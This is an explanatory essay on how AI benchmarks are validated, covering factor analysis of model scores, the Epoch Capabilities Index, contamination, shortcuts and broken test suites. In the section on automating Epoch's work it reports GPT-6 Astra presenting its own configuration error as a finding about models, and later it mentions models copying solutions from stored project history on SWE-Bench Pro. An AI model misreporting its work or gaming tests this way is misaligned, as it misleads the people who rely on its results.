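Freiesleben argues that researchers should build nomological networks for AI. He considers the causal account too demanding, because it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. Researchers have found parts of models that correspond to narrow concepts such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge, but he doubts these findings extend to an ability as broad as reasoning. He also thinks the professional standards' approach gives too little help in defining "reasoning".

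His procedure has four steps, with reasoning as the worked case:

1. **Draw up the network.** Freiesleben takes his from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely accepted map of human mental abilities. Reasoning covers tasks such as continuing sequences, solving syllogisms and planning. It should correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence.
2. **Make a benchmark for each task.** One item might be the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, with 21 as the correct continuation. The items should represent the task well, and two independently made sequence benchmarks should agree.
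3. **Combine the results.** A weighted average of the task scores becomes the reasoning score. Researchers calculate it for many models and check whether its correlations match the network.
4. **Resolve any conflicts.** If the correlations don't match, researchers revise the benchmarks or the network and try again.

If the results match the network's predictions, researchers can say that the benchmark measures reasoning relative to that network. This would be clearly better than collecting hard puzzles and calling the result a reasoning score, because the network's predictions can turn out to be wrong.

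It is less clear what should happen when they do fail. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory treats reasoning and acquired knowledge as separate abilities, but Desai and colleagues' benchmarks could hardly distinguish them. The benchmarks may be bad at separating the two, or the two may really go together in language models. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, since AI researchers have little experience of validating them. That seems reasonable, but if researchers can keep revising the network or the benchmarks until they match, the match is weak evidence that the benchmarks are valid. *Why Conventional Practices in Construct Validation Provide Limited Evidence of Construct Validity* lists three common practices that weaken validity evidence in psychology, one of which is changing the network after the results are in. It would help if researchers published the network in advance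 and stated which results would count against it.

Changing the network also changes what "reasoning" means. Freiesleben starts from a human theory partly so that the word keeps the meaning it has when we talk about people. If researchers revise the network until it fits language models, it may describe those models accurately, but a high "reasoning" score would no longer justify expecting from a model what we expect from a person who reasons well.

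His example of a mismatch is also flawed, because the theory concerns correlations across many test-takers, and these allow for exceptions. He says that a language model with very high reasoning and very low working memory would conflict with the theory, but one such model would not refute the correlations, just as one tall, light person does not refute the correlation between height and weight.

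Borsboom and colleagues doubted that relations to other constructs could identify a psychological attribute, because psychology's networks of such relations are too sparse. Freiesleben replies that AI researchers can build richer networks, since they can easily give the same model many more tests. More tests help, but they don't increase the variety of models being tested. Sühr and colleagues note that a public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them derived from a very small number of pre-trained models. Related models may show similar patterns of scores simply because they share a starting point.

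Unlike psychologists, AI researchers can also experiment on copies of the same test-taker. They could train one copy of a model on extra facts, leave another alone, and see whether the reasoning score rises along with the knowledge score. The result would be evidence about what causes the scores, and researchers wouldn't have to find a reasoning module inside the model first. Borsboom and colleagues' definition requires the attribute to be real, but not to sit in one identifiable part of the model. Freiesleben's networks seem most useful for stating precisely what a claim about reasoning implies, and experiments like this one could then test the claim.

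### What benchmark papers report

Bean and colleagues looked at how much of this work benchmark makers do. They searched 46,114 papers published at six leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024 and found 2,189 whose title or abstract mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They used a language model to narrow these to 522. Then 29 experts selected 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

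| Finding | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Use a contested definition | 47.8% of those with a definition |
| Present any evidence of validity | 53.4% |
| Compare the benchmark with others for similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Compare the results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Choose at least some items at random from a defined set of tasks | 17.1% |
| Use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

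The 53.4% figure is generous because it includes papers that only suggested their design captured users' intentions better. The 16.0% figure matters because small differences in score often decide which model gets called the best. If the items on a 100-item benchmark are a random sample, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so another model's score of 84% could easily be higher by chance.

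The review's measurements are only moderately reliable. Reviewers coded 46 of the papers twice, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some questions, such as whether a definition is contested, require much judgement, so the decimal places in the review's figures mean little. The review also doesn't cover benchmarks that companies published outside these conferences, or anything as recent as ARC-AGI-3. A benchmark may be valid even if its makers report no evidence of its validity, but users then have to take it on trust.

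### Human tests given to machines

Companies have published their models' results on law exams and university admission tests next to human candidates' results. Psychologists and educators have spent decades validating IQ tests and professional exams, but Sühr and colleagues argue that the validation applies only to the population for which the designers built the test. They point out that a heart rate monitor strapped to a robot arm may display a number even though the robot has no pulse.

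People who pass the bar exam usually have other qualities that a lawyer needs and that the exam doesn't test, such as knowing not to invent court cases. GPT-4 passed the exam, but we can't assume that a language model has those other qualities. Sühr and colleagues mention three American lawyers whom a judge sanctioned for citing cases that an AI had made up.

Comparing two groups on a test requires measurement invariance, which means that people with the same level of the construct have the same chance of getting each score, whichever group they belong to. An arithmetic test made of long English word problems would probably lack it. A native speaker and a recent immigrant might be equally good at arithmetic, but the immigrant could lose marks for misunderstanding the wording. The difference in their scores would then partly reflect their English.

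A common way to check for invariance is to model the answer to each item as

X = α + λξ + ε

Here ξ is the test-taker's level of the construct, α is the item's baseline, and ε is noise. The loading, λ, is how strongly the answer depends on the construct. If the baselines or loadings differ between the groups, the same total score can correspond to different levels of the construct in each group.

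Sühr and colleagues give the example of a personality questionnaire item about whether people are inventive and find clever ways to do things. The item is supposed to measure open-mindedness. Its loading on that trait was 0.60 among 470 people and 0.25 across 100 runs of GPT-4. Squaring these loadings gives the share of the variation in answers that open-mindedness accounts for, which was 36% in people and about 6% in GPT-4. In GPT-4, the item loaded almost as strongly on neuroticism, at 0.24.

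Comparing average scores would have missed this. A model that answers "strongly agree" to every item averages 3 out of 5, because the questionnaire balances items such as "I am outgoing" with opposites such as "I am quiet". The human averages on the five traits range from 2.89 to 3.66, so this model's averages could look quite human.

This is a good reason not to give GPT-4 that questionnaire, but it is weaker evidence about IQ tests. The study concerns personality, and it treats 100 runs of one model as 100 people. People differ in lasting ways, whereas runs of the same model differ largely by chance, so weak loadings are not very surprising. Sühr and colleagues accept that treating runs as people is open to dispute, although they report that other set-ups didn't show invariance either.

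Equal scores on ARC-AGI-3 might not show that a person and a model are equally able to explore or plan. Its makers designed it for both people and AI, but people see the grids while models read them as text. One level might be hard for a person because its pattern is difficult to see, and another might be hard for a model because it loses track of the cells. Comparing which levels are difficult for people and for models would partly test this.

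Human tests can still be useful if used with care. A model's bar exam score is direct evidence of whether it answers the exam's questions better than most candidates. That comparison doesn't require invariance, but the further claim that the model has the same legal ability as those candidates does. Freiesleben thinks established tests can guide the design of new ones, although testers shouldn't simply adopt them, partly because of contamination. *AI Psychometrics* (2026) treats the transfer of human tests to language models as something to test, with hypotheses such as that language models' answers will lead to the same psychological model as people's answers do.

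Sühr and colleagues would allow testers to recalibrate human tests for machines. They also say that anyone who claims to measure machine "intelligence" should show strong correlations with indicators of the human trait. This would probably require some tests made for people. An IQ test could be one of them, but until someone has shown invariance, a model's result should count as a score on those questions, not as an IQ.

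## Whether benchmark scores share one general factor, and what it predicts

In 1904, the English psychologist Charles Spearman found that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. Later researchers have found the same pattern in almost every large collection of mental tests. Spearman thought that all the tests draw on a single general ability, known as the general factor, or *g*. Language models that score well on one benchmark also tend to score well on others, and researchers have used Spearman's method to look for a *g* in their scores.

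### How researchers get a factor from correlations

The method, factor analysis, explains many correlations by a few dimensions that nobody observes directly. If there is only one dimension, a test-taker's score on test i is

xᵢ = λᵢg + eᵢ

The score x and the factor g both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. λ is the test's loading on the factor, and e covers everything else that affects the score, such as luck and skills that only this test needs. If these other influences are unrelated across tests, two tests can correlate only through g, and their correlation is the product of their loadings.

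Suppose that four tests have these correlations:

| | Number series | Puzzles | Digit recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Number series | | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Puzzles | | | 0.42 |

Multiplying the vocabulary test's correlations with number series and puzzles, then dividing by the correlation between those two, gives the square of its loading, because the other loadings cancel out. The result is λ² = 0.72 × 0.63 ÷ 0.56 = 0.81, so the loading is 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 for number series and 0.7 for puzzles.

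So far this proves little, because some loadings will usually fit any three positively correlated tests. The fourth test provides a real check. Its correlation of 0.54 with vocabulary implies a loading of 0.54 ÷ 0.9 = 0.6. The predicted correlations are then 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 with number series and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 with puzzles, which match the observed values.

Squaring the loadings shows that g accounts for 81%, 64%, 49% and 36% of the variation in the four tests' scores, or 57.5% overall. Real correlations never fit this neatly, so researchers use software to find the loadings that fit best, and they add more factors if one leaves too much unexplained.

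### The same correlations without a general ability

In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that Spearman's pattern doesn't require a general ability. In his account, the mind has many small, independent abilities, each test draws on a different sample of them, and tests correlate because their samples overlap.

Suppose there are 100 such abilities and each person has a fifty-fifty chance of having each one. A person's score on a test is the number of abilities they have among those the test uses. If the vocabulary test uses 81 abilities and the number series test uses 64, both picked at random, the two tests will have about 52 in common (81% of 64). Their correlation is this overlap divided by the square root of 81 × 64, which is 52 ÷ 72 = 0.72, as in the table. If puzzles use 49 abilities and digit recall uses 36, the other five correlations also match. A factor analysis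 would produce a strong general factor, even though the example contains only small, separate abilities and no general one.

The factor would still be informative, since it would roughly track how many of the 100 abilities a person has. But coaching someone in one small ability would help only on the tests that use it, whereas increasing Spearman's g would help on every test. We can't distinguish the two accounts from correlations alone, but an experiment that changes one ability and then measures the others might distinguish them.

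### The factor among language models

Factor analysis needs many test-takers, and for a long time there were too few capable language models. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) had only 29 in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks and extracted three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The bias benchmark BBQ loaded on the reasoning factor, which fits the later finding by Desai and colleagues that BBQ ranks models much as reasoning tests do. With so few models, the three-factor solution fitted the data poorly by the usual standards.

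Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They expected separate factors for abilities such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, as in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, but couldn't fit a statistical model with that structure. The data instead fit a model with a general factor that loaded on every test and a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. They called it "artificial general ability", and in their subtitle they ask whether the results indicate general intelligence or "achievement", meaning what a model has learned in training.

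Newer studies report even stronger factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten well-known benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation. Each benchmark had a loading of at least 0.76 on that factor. The paper treats this partly as a fault in the benchmarks, since ten tests that measure the same thing provide little more information than one. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found that one factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks.

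These percentages aren't directly comparable because the 90% comes from principal component analysis, a related method that treats all variation as if the tests had it in common and so tends to produce higher shares. Two of the five benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, also both test math. The same paper found a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, the coding benchmark among the five, and MMLU-Pro, a hard general-knowledge test, and concludes that the two abilities are nearly independent. But the models that took both tests may instead have been too similar in coding ability for a correlation to appear.

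### Two unrelated skills that grow with size

Larger language models usually do better on almost everything. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and nothing quite like it varies among people. Size alone can produce a general factor. Imagine twelve models with these scores for arithmetic and translation:

| Parameters | Arithmetic and translation scores of four models |
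|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25 and 25; 25 and 35; 35 and 25; 35 and 35 |
| 10 billion | 45 and 45; 45 and 55; 55 and 45; 55 and 55 |
| 100 billion | 65 and 65; 65 and 75; 75 and 65; 75 and 75 |

Among models of the same size, the correlation between arithmetic and translation scores is exactly zero. Across all twelve models it is 0.91, because the models differ in size. Someone who didn't know the sizes could easily mistake this for evidence of one underlying ability. If the average for each size is subtracted from the scores, every model is 5 points above or below average on each skill, in all four combinations, and the correlation disappears.

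In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that something like this happened in the earlier studies. Kearns uses the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a multiple-choice benchmark. The tasks include keeping track of objects as people swap them and detecting sarcasm. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. Correlations ranged from 0.11, between a task about sports and a logic puzzle about liars, to 0.93, between two tasks about looking up facts in lists.

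Kearns then removed the part of each score that size predicted, and the average correlation fell to 0.48. In the toy case it would have fallen to zero, so size explains some of the agreement between these tasks but far from all of it. But parameter count is a crude measure of scale, because two models of the same size may have trained on very different amounts of text. A better measure might explain more of the agreement.

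For the main comparison, Kearns started from an ordinary factor analysis and made two changes. One was to let each ability depend on size:

ability = w × log(size) + remainder

The other was to replace the straight line between abilities and scores with an S-shaped curve, because scores can't fall far below guessing or rise above 100%. Kearns calls the version with both changes the structured capabilities model. Each version had five factors, and the largest ones accounted for these shares of the variation that the tasks had in common:

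| Version | Largest factors |
|---|---|
| Straight line, no size term | 72%, 16% |
| Curve, no size term | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Curve and size term | 41%, 36%, 14% |

Kearns concludes from the drop between the first and last rows that the dominant factor was illusory, a stand-in for size. But the middle row shows an equally large drop without the size term, so the curve caused it. Size also accounted for only about 47% of the variation in the original dominant factor.

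The statistical case for including size is mixed. AIC and BIC, two standard criteria that reward simplicity, favoured the versions with the size term, while measures of how closely a version fits the data favoured those without it. Three large factors also don't rule out a general ability, because Kearns allowed the factors to correlate, and correlated factors may have a common source.

Another gap in the argument is that a factor driven by model size could still reflect real ability. Suppose a psychologist gives vocabulary and arithmetic tests to children between 5 and 15. The scores will correlate strongly, mostly because of age. That correlation isn't a discovery about intelligence, but the older children really do know more words and can do harder sums. Size may likewise make models more capable, in which case it would explain where their ability comes from.

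### Item response theory and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Factor analysis works best when all the test-takers have taken the same tests. Language models rarely have, because developers stop reporting old benchmarks once every new model gets nearly full marks. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, offers a way round this. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each item a difficulty β and a slope α. The chance of a right answer is

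P = c + (1 − c) ÷ (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

Here c is the chance of guessing correctly, which is 0.25 for a question with four options. For an item that nobody can guess, c is 0, and P is 50% when ability equals difficulty. If such an item has a slope of 1, P is 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty and 88% when it is two units above. With a slope of 2, the figures are 88% and 98%. An item with a steep slope separates test-takers well if their ability is close to its difficulty, but provides little information about anyone far above or below.

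This formula can be used to compare two models even if they share no benchmark. Suppose one was tested only on an old benchmark and the other only on a new one, but several other models were tested on both. Those other models' results show how much harder the new benchmark is, which puts the first two on the same scale.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which treats a whole benchmark as one item and fits an S-shaped curve to the scores. The index covers more than 40 benchmarks, according to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and includes only models with results on at least four of them. Some results come from Epoch AI's own tests and others from leaderboards or model developers, who may have used different harnesses or published only their better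 scores.

The scale has no natural zero, because adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. It has no natural unit either. Epoch AI fixed both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported on 11 November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 169. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 a week later.

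Scores on the index are meaningful only as differences between models. On any one benchmark, each point multiplies the odds of success by the same amount. If a benchmark's slope is 0.1 per point, a model that starts at 50% would score about 73% after gaining ten points and 88% after gaining twenty. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering. At that rate, Fable 5.2's five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra equals about four months of progress.

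Smaller differences are less certain. Epoch AI scores Claude Opus 4.7 at 156.3 and Opus 4.6 at 155.6, but the uncertainty interval for Opus 4.7 runs from 153.5 to 163.9. Scores also change when Epoch AI refits the curves to new results. When Lee compared GPT-6 Astra with its rivals in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, the model's score was 166, three points lower than in November.

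Lee also calculated separate values for mathematics and software engineering. Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall, and its 170 in mathematics was a record, but it trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering. The overall ranking would therefore have misled a programmer choosing between them. The formula for the index assumes one ability per model, so fitting it doesn't test whether one ability is enough to explain the scores.

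### Predicting other benchmarks

If the factor reflects something real, it should predict scores that weren't used to calculate it. In a 2024 study that Kearns describes, Ruan and colleagues reduced 77 models' results on seven benchmarks to three dimensions, the first of which accounted for about 80% of the variation. They then used these dimensions and the results of weaker models to predict how stronger models would do on more complex tasks. These predictions were better than those based on model size or computing used in training.

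Kearns ran a similar test, leaving out one of the 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks at a time. He used the weakest 80% of models' results on that task to link it to the abilities estimated from the other 18, then predicted how the top 20% would do. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured capabilities model and 1.47 for the method of Ruan and colleagues. That difference could easily be due to chance, and about 70% of it came from a single task. Predictions from size alone had an average error of 3.56 and were worse than both on every task. So a model's scores on other tasks contain a good deal of information that its size doesn't, which is evidence against the idea that the common factors only reflect size.

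It isn't clear how much a general factor contributed to the predictions, because both methods used five dimensions. The test was also fairly easy, since the missing task always came from the same multiple-choice benchmark as the others. METR's time horizon is a more independent comparison. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that the logarithm of the time horizon correlated closely with the Epoch Capabilities Index until METR's tasks became too easy for the most capable models.

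ARC-AGI-3 looks like a harder case. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra were only four points apart on the index, at 162 and 166, but Astra scored eight times as high on ARC-AGI-3 with the same harness. The benchmark may have a very steep slope, or it may depend on something that Astra gained and that most other benchmarks hardly measure. Two models are too few to tell which explanation is right.

### Predicting useful work

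To find out whether models with high benchmark scores can do a job, Epoch AI gave six models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. On every task, Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it.

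A careful researcher would probably have caught some of the mistakes. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit too low for the tested models to finish their answers, and 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart. Both models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis.

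*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer models in November. None met the standard for an employee, although two held the top places on Epoch AI's own index.

The tasks come from one small research organisation, and Epoch AI had dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt. Dropping tasks that AI can already do makes AI look less ready than it is. Even so, the result illustrates that a general factor can rank models correctly without showing whether even the best of them is good enough. If every model did half as well at real work as its benchmark scores suggested, the correlation between the two would be perfect, but an employer who relied on the scores would expect twice the performance the models delivered.

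Other tests of paid work suggest that the ranking does carry over to some extent. The Remote Labor Index consists of freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges compare the AI's work with a professional's. *A significant increase in digital labor automation*, a project update republished by Human Progress, reports that the best agent did as well as the professional on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out, and that the rate has since risen quickly. Claude Fable 5 had the highest result at the time of the update. Some of the improvement came from better software around the newer models.

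*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 professional tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering, where its predecessor had also trailed in Lee's comparison. The general ranking and the exception for software engineering both appeared again on this new set of tasks.

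It is hard to say how well even these tasks represent a job. APEX-Agents, for example, is a benchmark based on the work of investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers. Professionals wrote its tasks, then made them harder, partly with the help of language models. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* says it is unclear how much this made the tasks differ from actual work.

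### Why a good predictor may not be intelligence

Rich countries tend to have better school results, longer lives and more Olympic medals than poor ones. A factor analysis of countries would probably find a strong general factor that also predicted results left out of the analysis. This would not show that a country's surgeons and swimmers use the same ability, because much of the correlation comes from money, which pays for hospitals and swimming pools separately.

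Epoch AI suggests that AI companies may similarly want every new model to improve in many fields and so buy training data for each one. Scores would then rise together without any common ability, much as in Thomson's account. Alternatively, models may have something like a general capability, perhaps how long they can reason coherently.

Epoch AI has some evidence that models' skills extend beyond what companies train for. Models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch keeps unnamed and that companies are unlikely to have specifically trained them on. On MirrorCode, which asks for large software packages written from scratch, models do nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. Neither result would be likely if companies were only adding separate skills. But companies do train models on tasks similar to these, and it is less clear whether skills also extend to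 work that is harder to check.

Experiments on copies of a model would be a more direct test here too. If extra training in mathematics also improved a copy's legal analysis and graphic design, a common ability would be a good explanation, although the copy might just have learned to follow instructions better.

Even a real common ability wouldn't be intelligence in every sense. Chollet's definition concerns how efficiently a system learns, but most of the benchmarks behind the factor measure what a model can already do when testing begins. Epoch AI's EBR-bench has models play a long strategic board game repeatedly. As of August 2026, the models played reasonably well from the start but had improved little or not at all with practice.

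## How a score and an ability can come apart

A student who has seen the exam paper in advance can get full marks without knowing the subject, and one who knows the subject can fail because of a fever. Linguists and psychologists describe such cases using Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence, which is the underlying ability, and performance, which is what someone does on a particular occasion.

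A machine's score can also fail to reflect its ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a false-belief test, which checks whether the test-taker understands that other people can believe things that aren't true. A base model, which hasn't been trained to follow instructions, may be unable to answer in the required format. But it may still have the competence if it gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. Comparisons with people can also be unfair, because people often get instructions and practice trials that models don't.

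The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word "anthropodenial" for dismissing an ability because an animal doesn't show it in a recognisably human way. In *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, Mitchell (2023) warns that people also readily make the opposite mistake of seeing understanding in anything that uses language fluently. Some did this in the 1960s with ELIZA, a chatbot that only filled in sentence templates.

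### Leaked answers

A model can score higher than its ability warrants if its training data contains the test items or close copies of them, a problem called contamination. Before publishing GPT-4's exam results in 2023, OpenAI searched the training data for exact copies of the questions, a method that misses reworded ones. Mitchell recounts that critics found signs of contamination on one coding benchmark, where GPT-4 did much better on problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, than on later ones.

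Stronger evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from public software projects. The model gets a description of a problem and the code from before a human programmer fixed it. It writes its own fix, and a program checks it with tests the model can't see. The original fixes are on the internet, so they can end up in training data.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) used GPT-5 to probe three models from different companies for memorized material. All three could reproduce the human-written fix or details of the task's wording for at least some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced both the description and the fix when given only a task's identification number.

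In another task, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't clearly ask for. While working on the problem, GPT-5.2 recalled that the software had gained such a parameter in about version 4.1. A good programmer who didn't know this could have written a working fix and still failed the tests. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark and stopped reporting them. Its examples prove that the models had seen some of the answers, but it didn't estimate how many points this added to their scores.

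One way to estimate the effect is to write new items that match the old ones and compare the scores. Researchers did this for GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, by commissioning a set of 1,000 similar problems called GSM1k. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new set, while the leading models showed little or no gap. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's text tended to have larger gaps, which suggests some memorisation. But a gap can also arise because the new problems are harder in some way that wasn't controlled for, or because a model has got used to the original's style.

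### Practice on near-copies

Keeping the test items secret doesn't stop developers from training on thousands of similar ones. ARC Prize suspects that this happened with its first two benchmarks, and *ARC-AGI-3* gives one piece of evidence. ARC puzzles use numbers to represent colours, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta. The prompt mentioned neither the benchmark's name nor this colour code, yet Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning about a puzzle.

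The model had evidently recognised the benchmark from the format of the grids. The colour code is public, and a model could pick it up from ordinary web pages about ARC, so this doesn't show that Google had trained it on masses of invented puzzles.

ARC Prize's competitions provide better evidence of what specialised training can do. A team from Nvidia won the 2025 contest with 24% on ARC-AGI-2, using a fairly small model and many artificial puzzles. Faisal reports that this year a model trained from scratch scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard with only 76 million parameters, vastly fewer than commercial language models have. The small model may have learned something about coloured grids, but its score is no reason to expect it to do well at other tasks.

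A system that practices on near-copies of test puzzles does learn to solve puzzles of that kind, but its score isn't evidence of how it handles something new. ARC Prize tries to prevent this misreading by testing only general-purpose commercial models, not systems built for its games. But it accesses those models through the companies' interfaces, which don't show what the models were trained on.

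ARC Prize also requires companies not to keep the data from its tests, and it watches for leaks by comparing scores on the public games with scores on the 55 semi-private games it uses for its leaderboard. This comparison isn't much use unless one knows what gap to expect without leaks, and its documents are inconsistent about which set is harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private games as significantly more difficult, whereas ARC Prize's current testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. In the same harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits the paper better than the policy.

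### Shortcuts and altered items

A system can also correctly answer test items it has never seen by using a shortcut, a rule that works on the test but fails when incidental features change. Mitchell describes a program that identified malignant tumours in photographs of skin partly by whether the picture contained a ruler, which photographs of harmless growths usually lacked. Another system, tested on a reasoning benchmark, had learned to favour answers containing words such as "not", which were more likely to be correct.

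Researchers look for shortcuts by changing something that shouldn't matter and seeing whether the score falls. The best-known example for language models is GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues built in 2024 from 100 GSM8K problems. Adding one irrelevant clause to a problem cut accuracy by up to 65%, and many people took this as proof that language models don't reason.

Later work makes that conclusion look too strong. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examined GSM-Symbolic with stricter statistics, though only on small, older models. For five models, the altered versions made no reliable difference under any of the prompts it tried. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) altered the same 100 problems in seven ways, by increasing amounts. The stronger models largely coped with changes in format and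 wording. They failed most clearly on questions with an impossible premise, which they should have declined to answer.

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used altered items to test competence. They argue that a model that has mastered a rule should apply it correctly regardless of the problem's length or wording. Their problems describe a line of people. A model reads in shuffled order that Amy is in front of Bob, Bob is in front of Carl, and so on, and has to say whether Amy is in front of Dan. A second version has the same answer but rewords some of the sentences, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy."

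With 1,024 people in the line, GPT-4.1 answered 77.5% of the original problems correctly, but it got both versions right in only 56.8% of pairs and exactly one right in 32.7%. Every answer is yes or no, so guessing would get 50% of the original problems right and both versions right in 25% of pairs. Replacing "in front of" and "behind" with "left of" and "right of" lowered the model's accuracy across all line lengths from 93.1% to 70.9%. With the new words, it answered yes to 78% of the original problems, although yes was correct for only half of them.

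GPT-4.1 answers without reasoning first. Jiang and Zhai also tested GPT-5.4 at several levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Original version | Reworded version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 82.6% |
| Low | 97.7% | 96.9% |
| Medium | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| High | 99.9% | 99.4% |

These are averages over lines of up to 1,024 people. Within that range, reasoning almost eliminated the effect of rewording. In a separate set of problems with lines of 2,048 people, the model at high effort scored 94.0% on the original version and 65.0% on the reworded one, although that set also presented the problems differently.

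These last failures are doubtful evidence against the model's competence. Many people who understand what "in front of" means would make a mistake somewhere in 2,048 shuffled sentences. Chomsky drew his distinction partly to separate such lapses of memory and attention from ignorance of the rule, so a standard that requires correct answers at every length is stricter than his.

Jiang and Zhai acknowledge that the test also has a shortcut. Every question is about the two people at the ends of the line. Only one sentence mentions the person at the front, and it shows which end they are at, so a model can answer correctly without linking the sentences into a chain.

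### Wrong keys and lenient scoring

Some scores are wrong because the test contains errors. *Jais 3* (2026), which introduces a language model for Arabic, includes an audit of 15 sets of Arabic test questions. The auditors removed 3,634 of the 69,168 questions, or 5.3%. The share removed ranged from 0.6% in a set about culture to 18.2% in a medical set. About half of the removed questions had a wrong answer in the answer key.

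A capable system usually loses marks when the answer key is wrong. ArabicMMLU, which describes another such benchmark, reports that errors in the key limit realistic scores to about 96%. But a system that had memorised the key could score higher by repeating its errors, so near the top of the scale a higher score may indicate memorisation rather than greater ability.

Programming tests can accept fixes that don't work. In February, OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a partly automated review judged 27.4% of them broken, and a separate review by software engineers judged 34.1% broken. In 4.1% of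 all tasks according to the first review, and 9.4% according to the second, the main fault was a test too weak to catch an incomplete solution.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a blog post about an earlier audit of 100 tasks, describes two tasks with faulty tests. One task is to let people register on a website with an invitation and no email address. Both of its tests supply an email address, so code that still requires one could pass. In the other task, the original programmer mistakenly made "is not one of" behave the same as "is one of". The benchmark copied tests that expect this behavior, so a correct solution fails them.

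If about 30% of the tasks are broken, sound tasks can account for at most 70 points of the 80.3% pass rate, so at least ten points must come from tasks where a pass means little. Some of those passes may be due to weak tests, and others to lucky guesses about unstated requirements. Some models also copied the solutions from the projects' stored history. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark for this reason.

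Faults that lower scores can be much larger. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to audit six physics benchmarks and find out who was to blame for each apparent error by GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Benchmark | Faulty question or key | Faulty grading | Model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
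| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CritPt | 21 | unknown | 5 |
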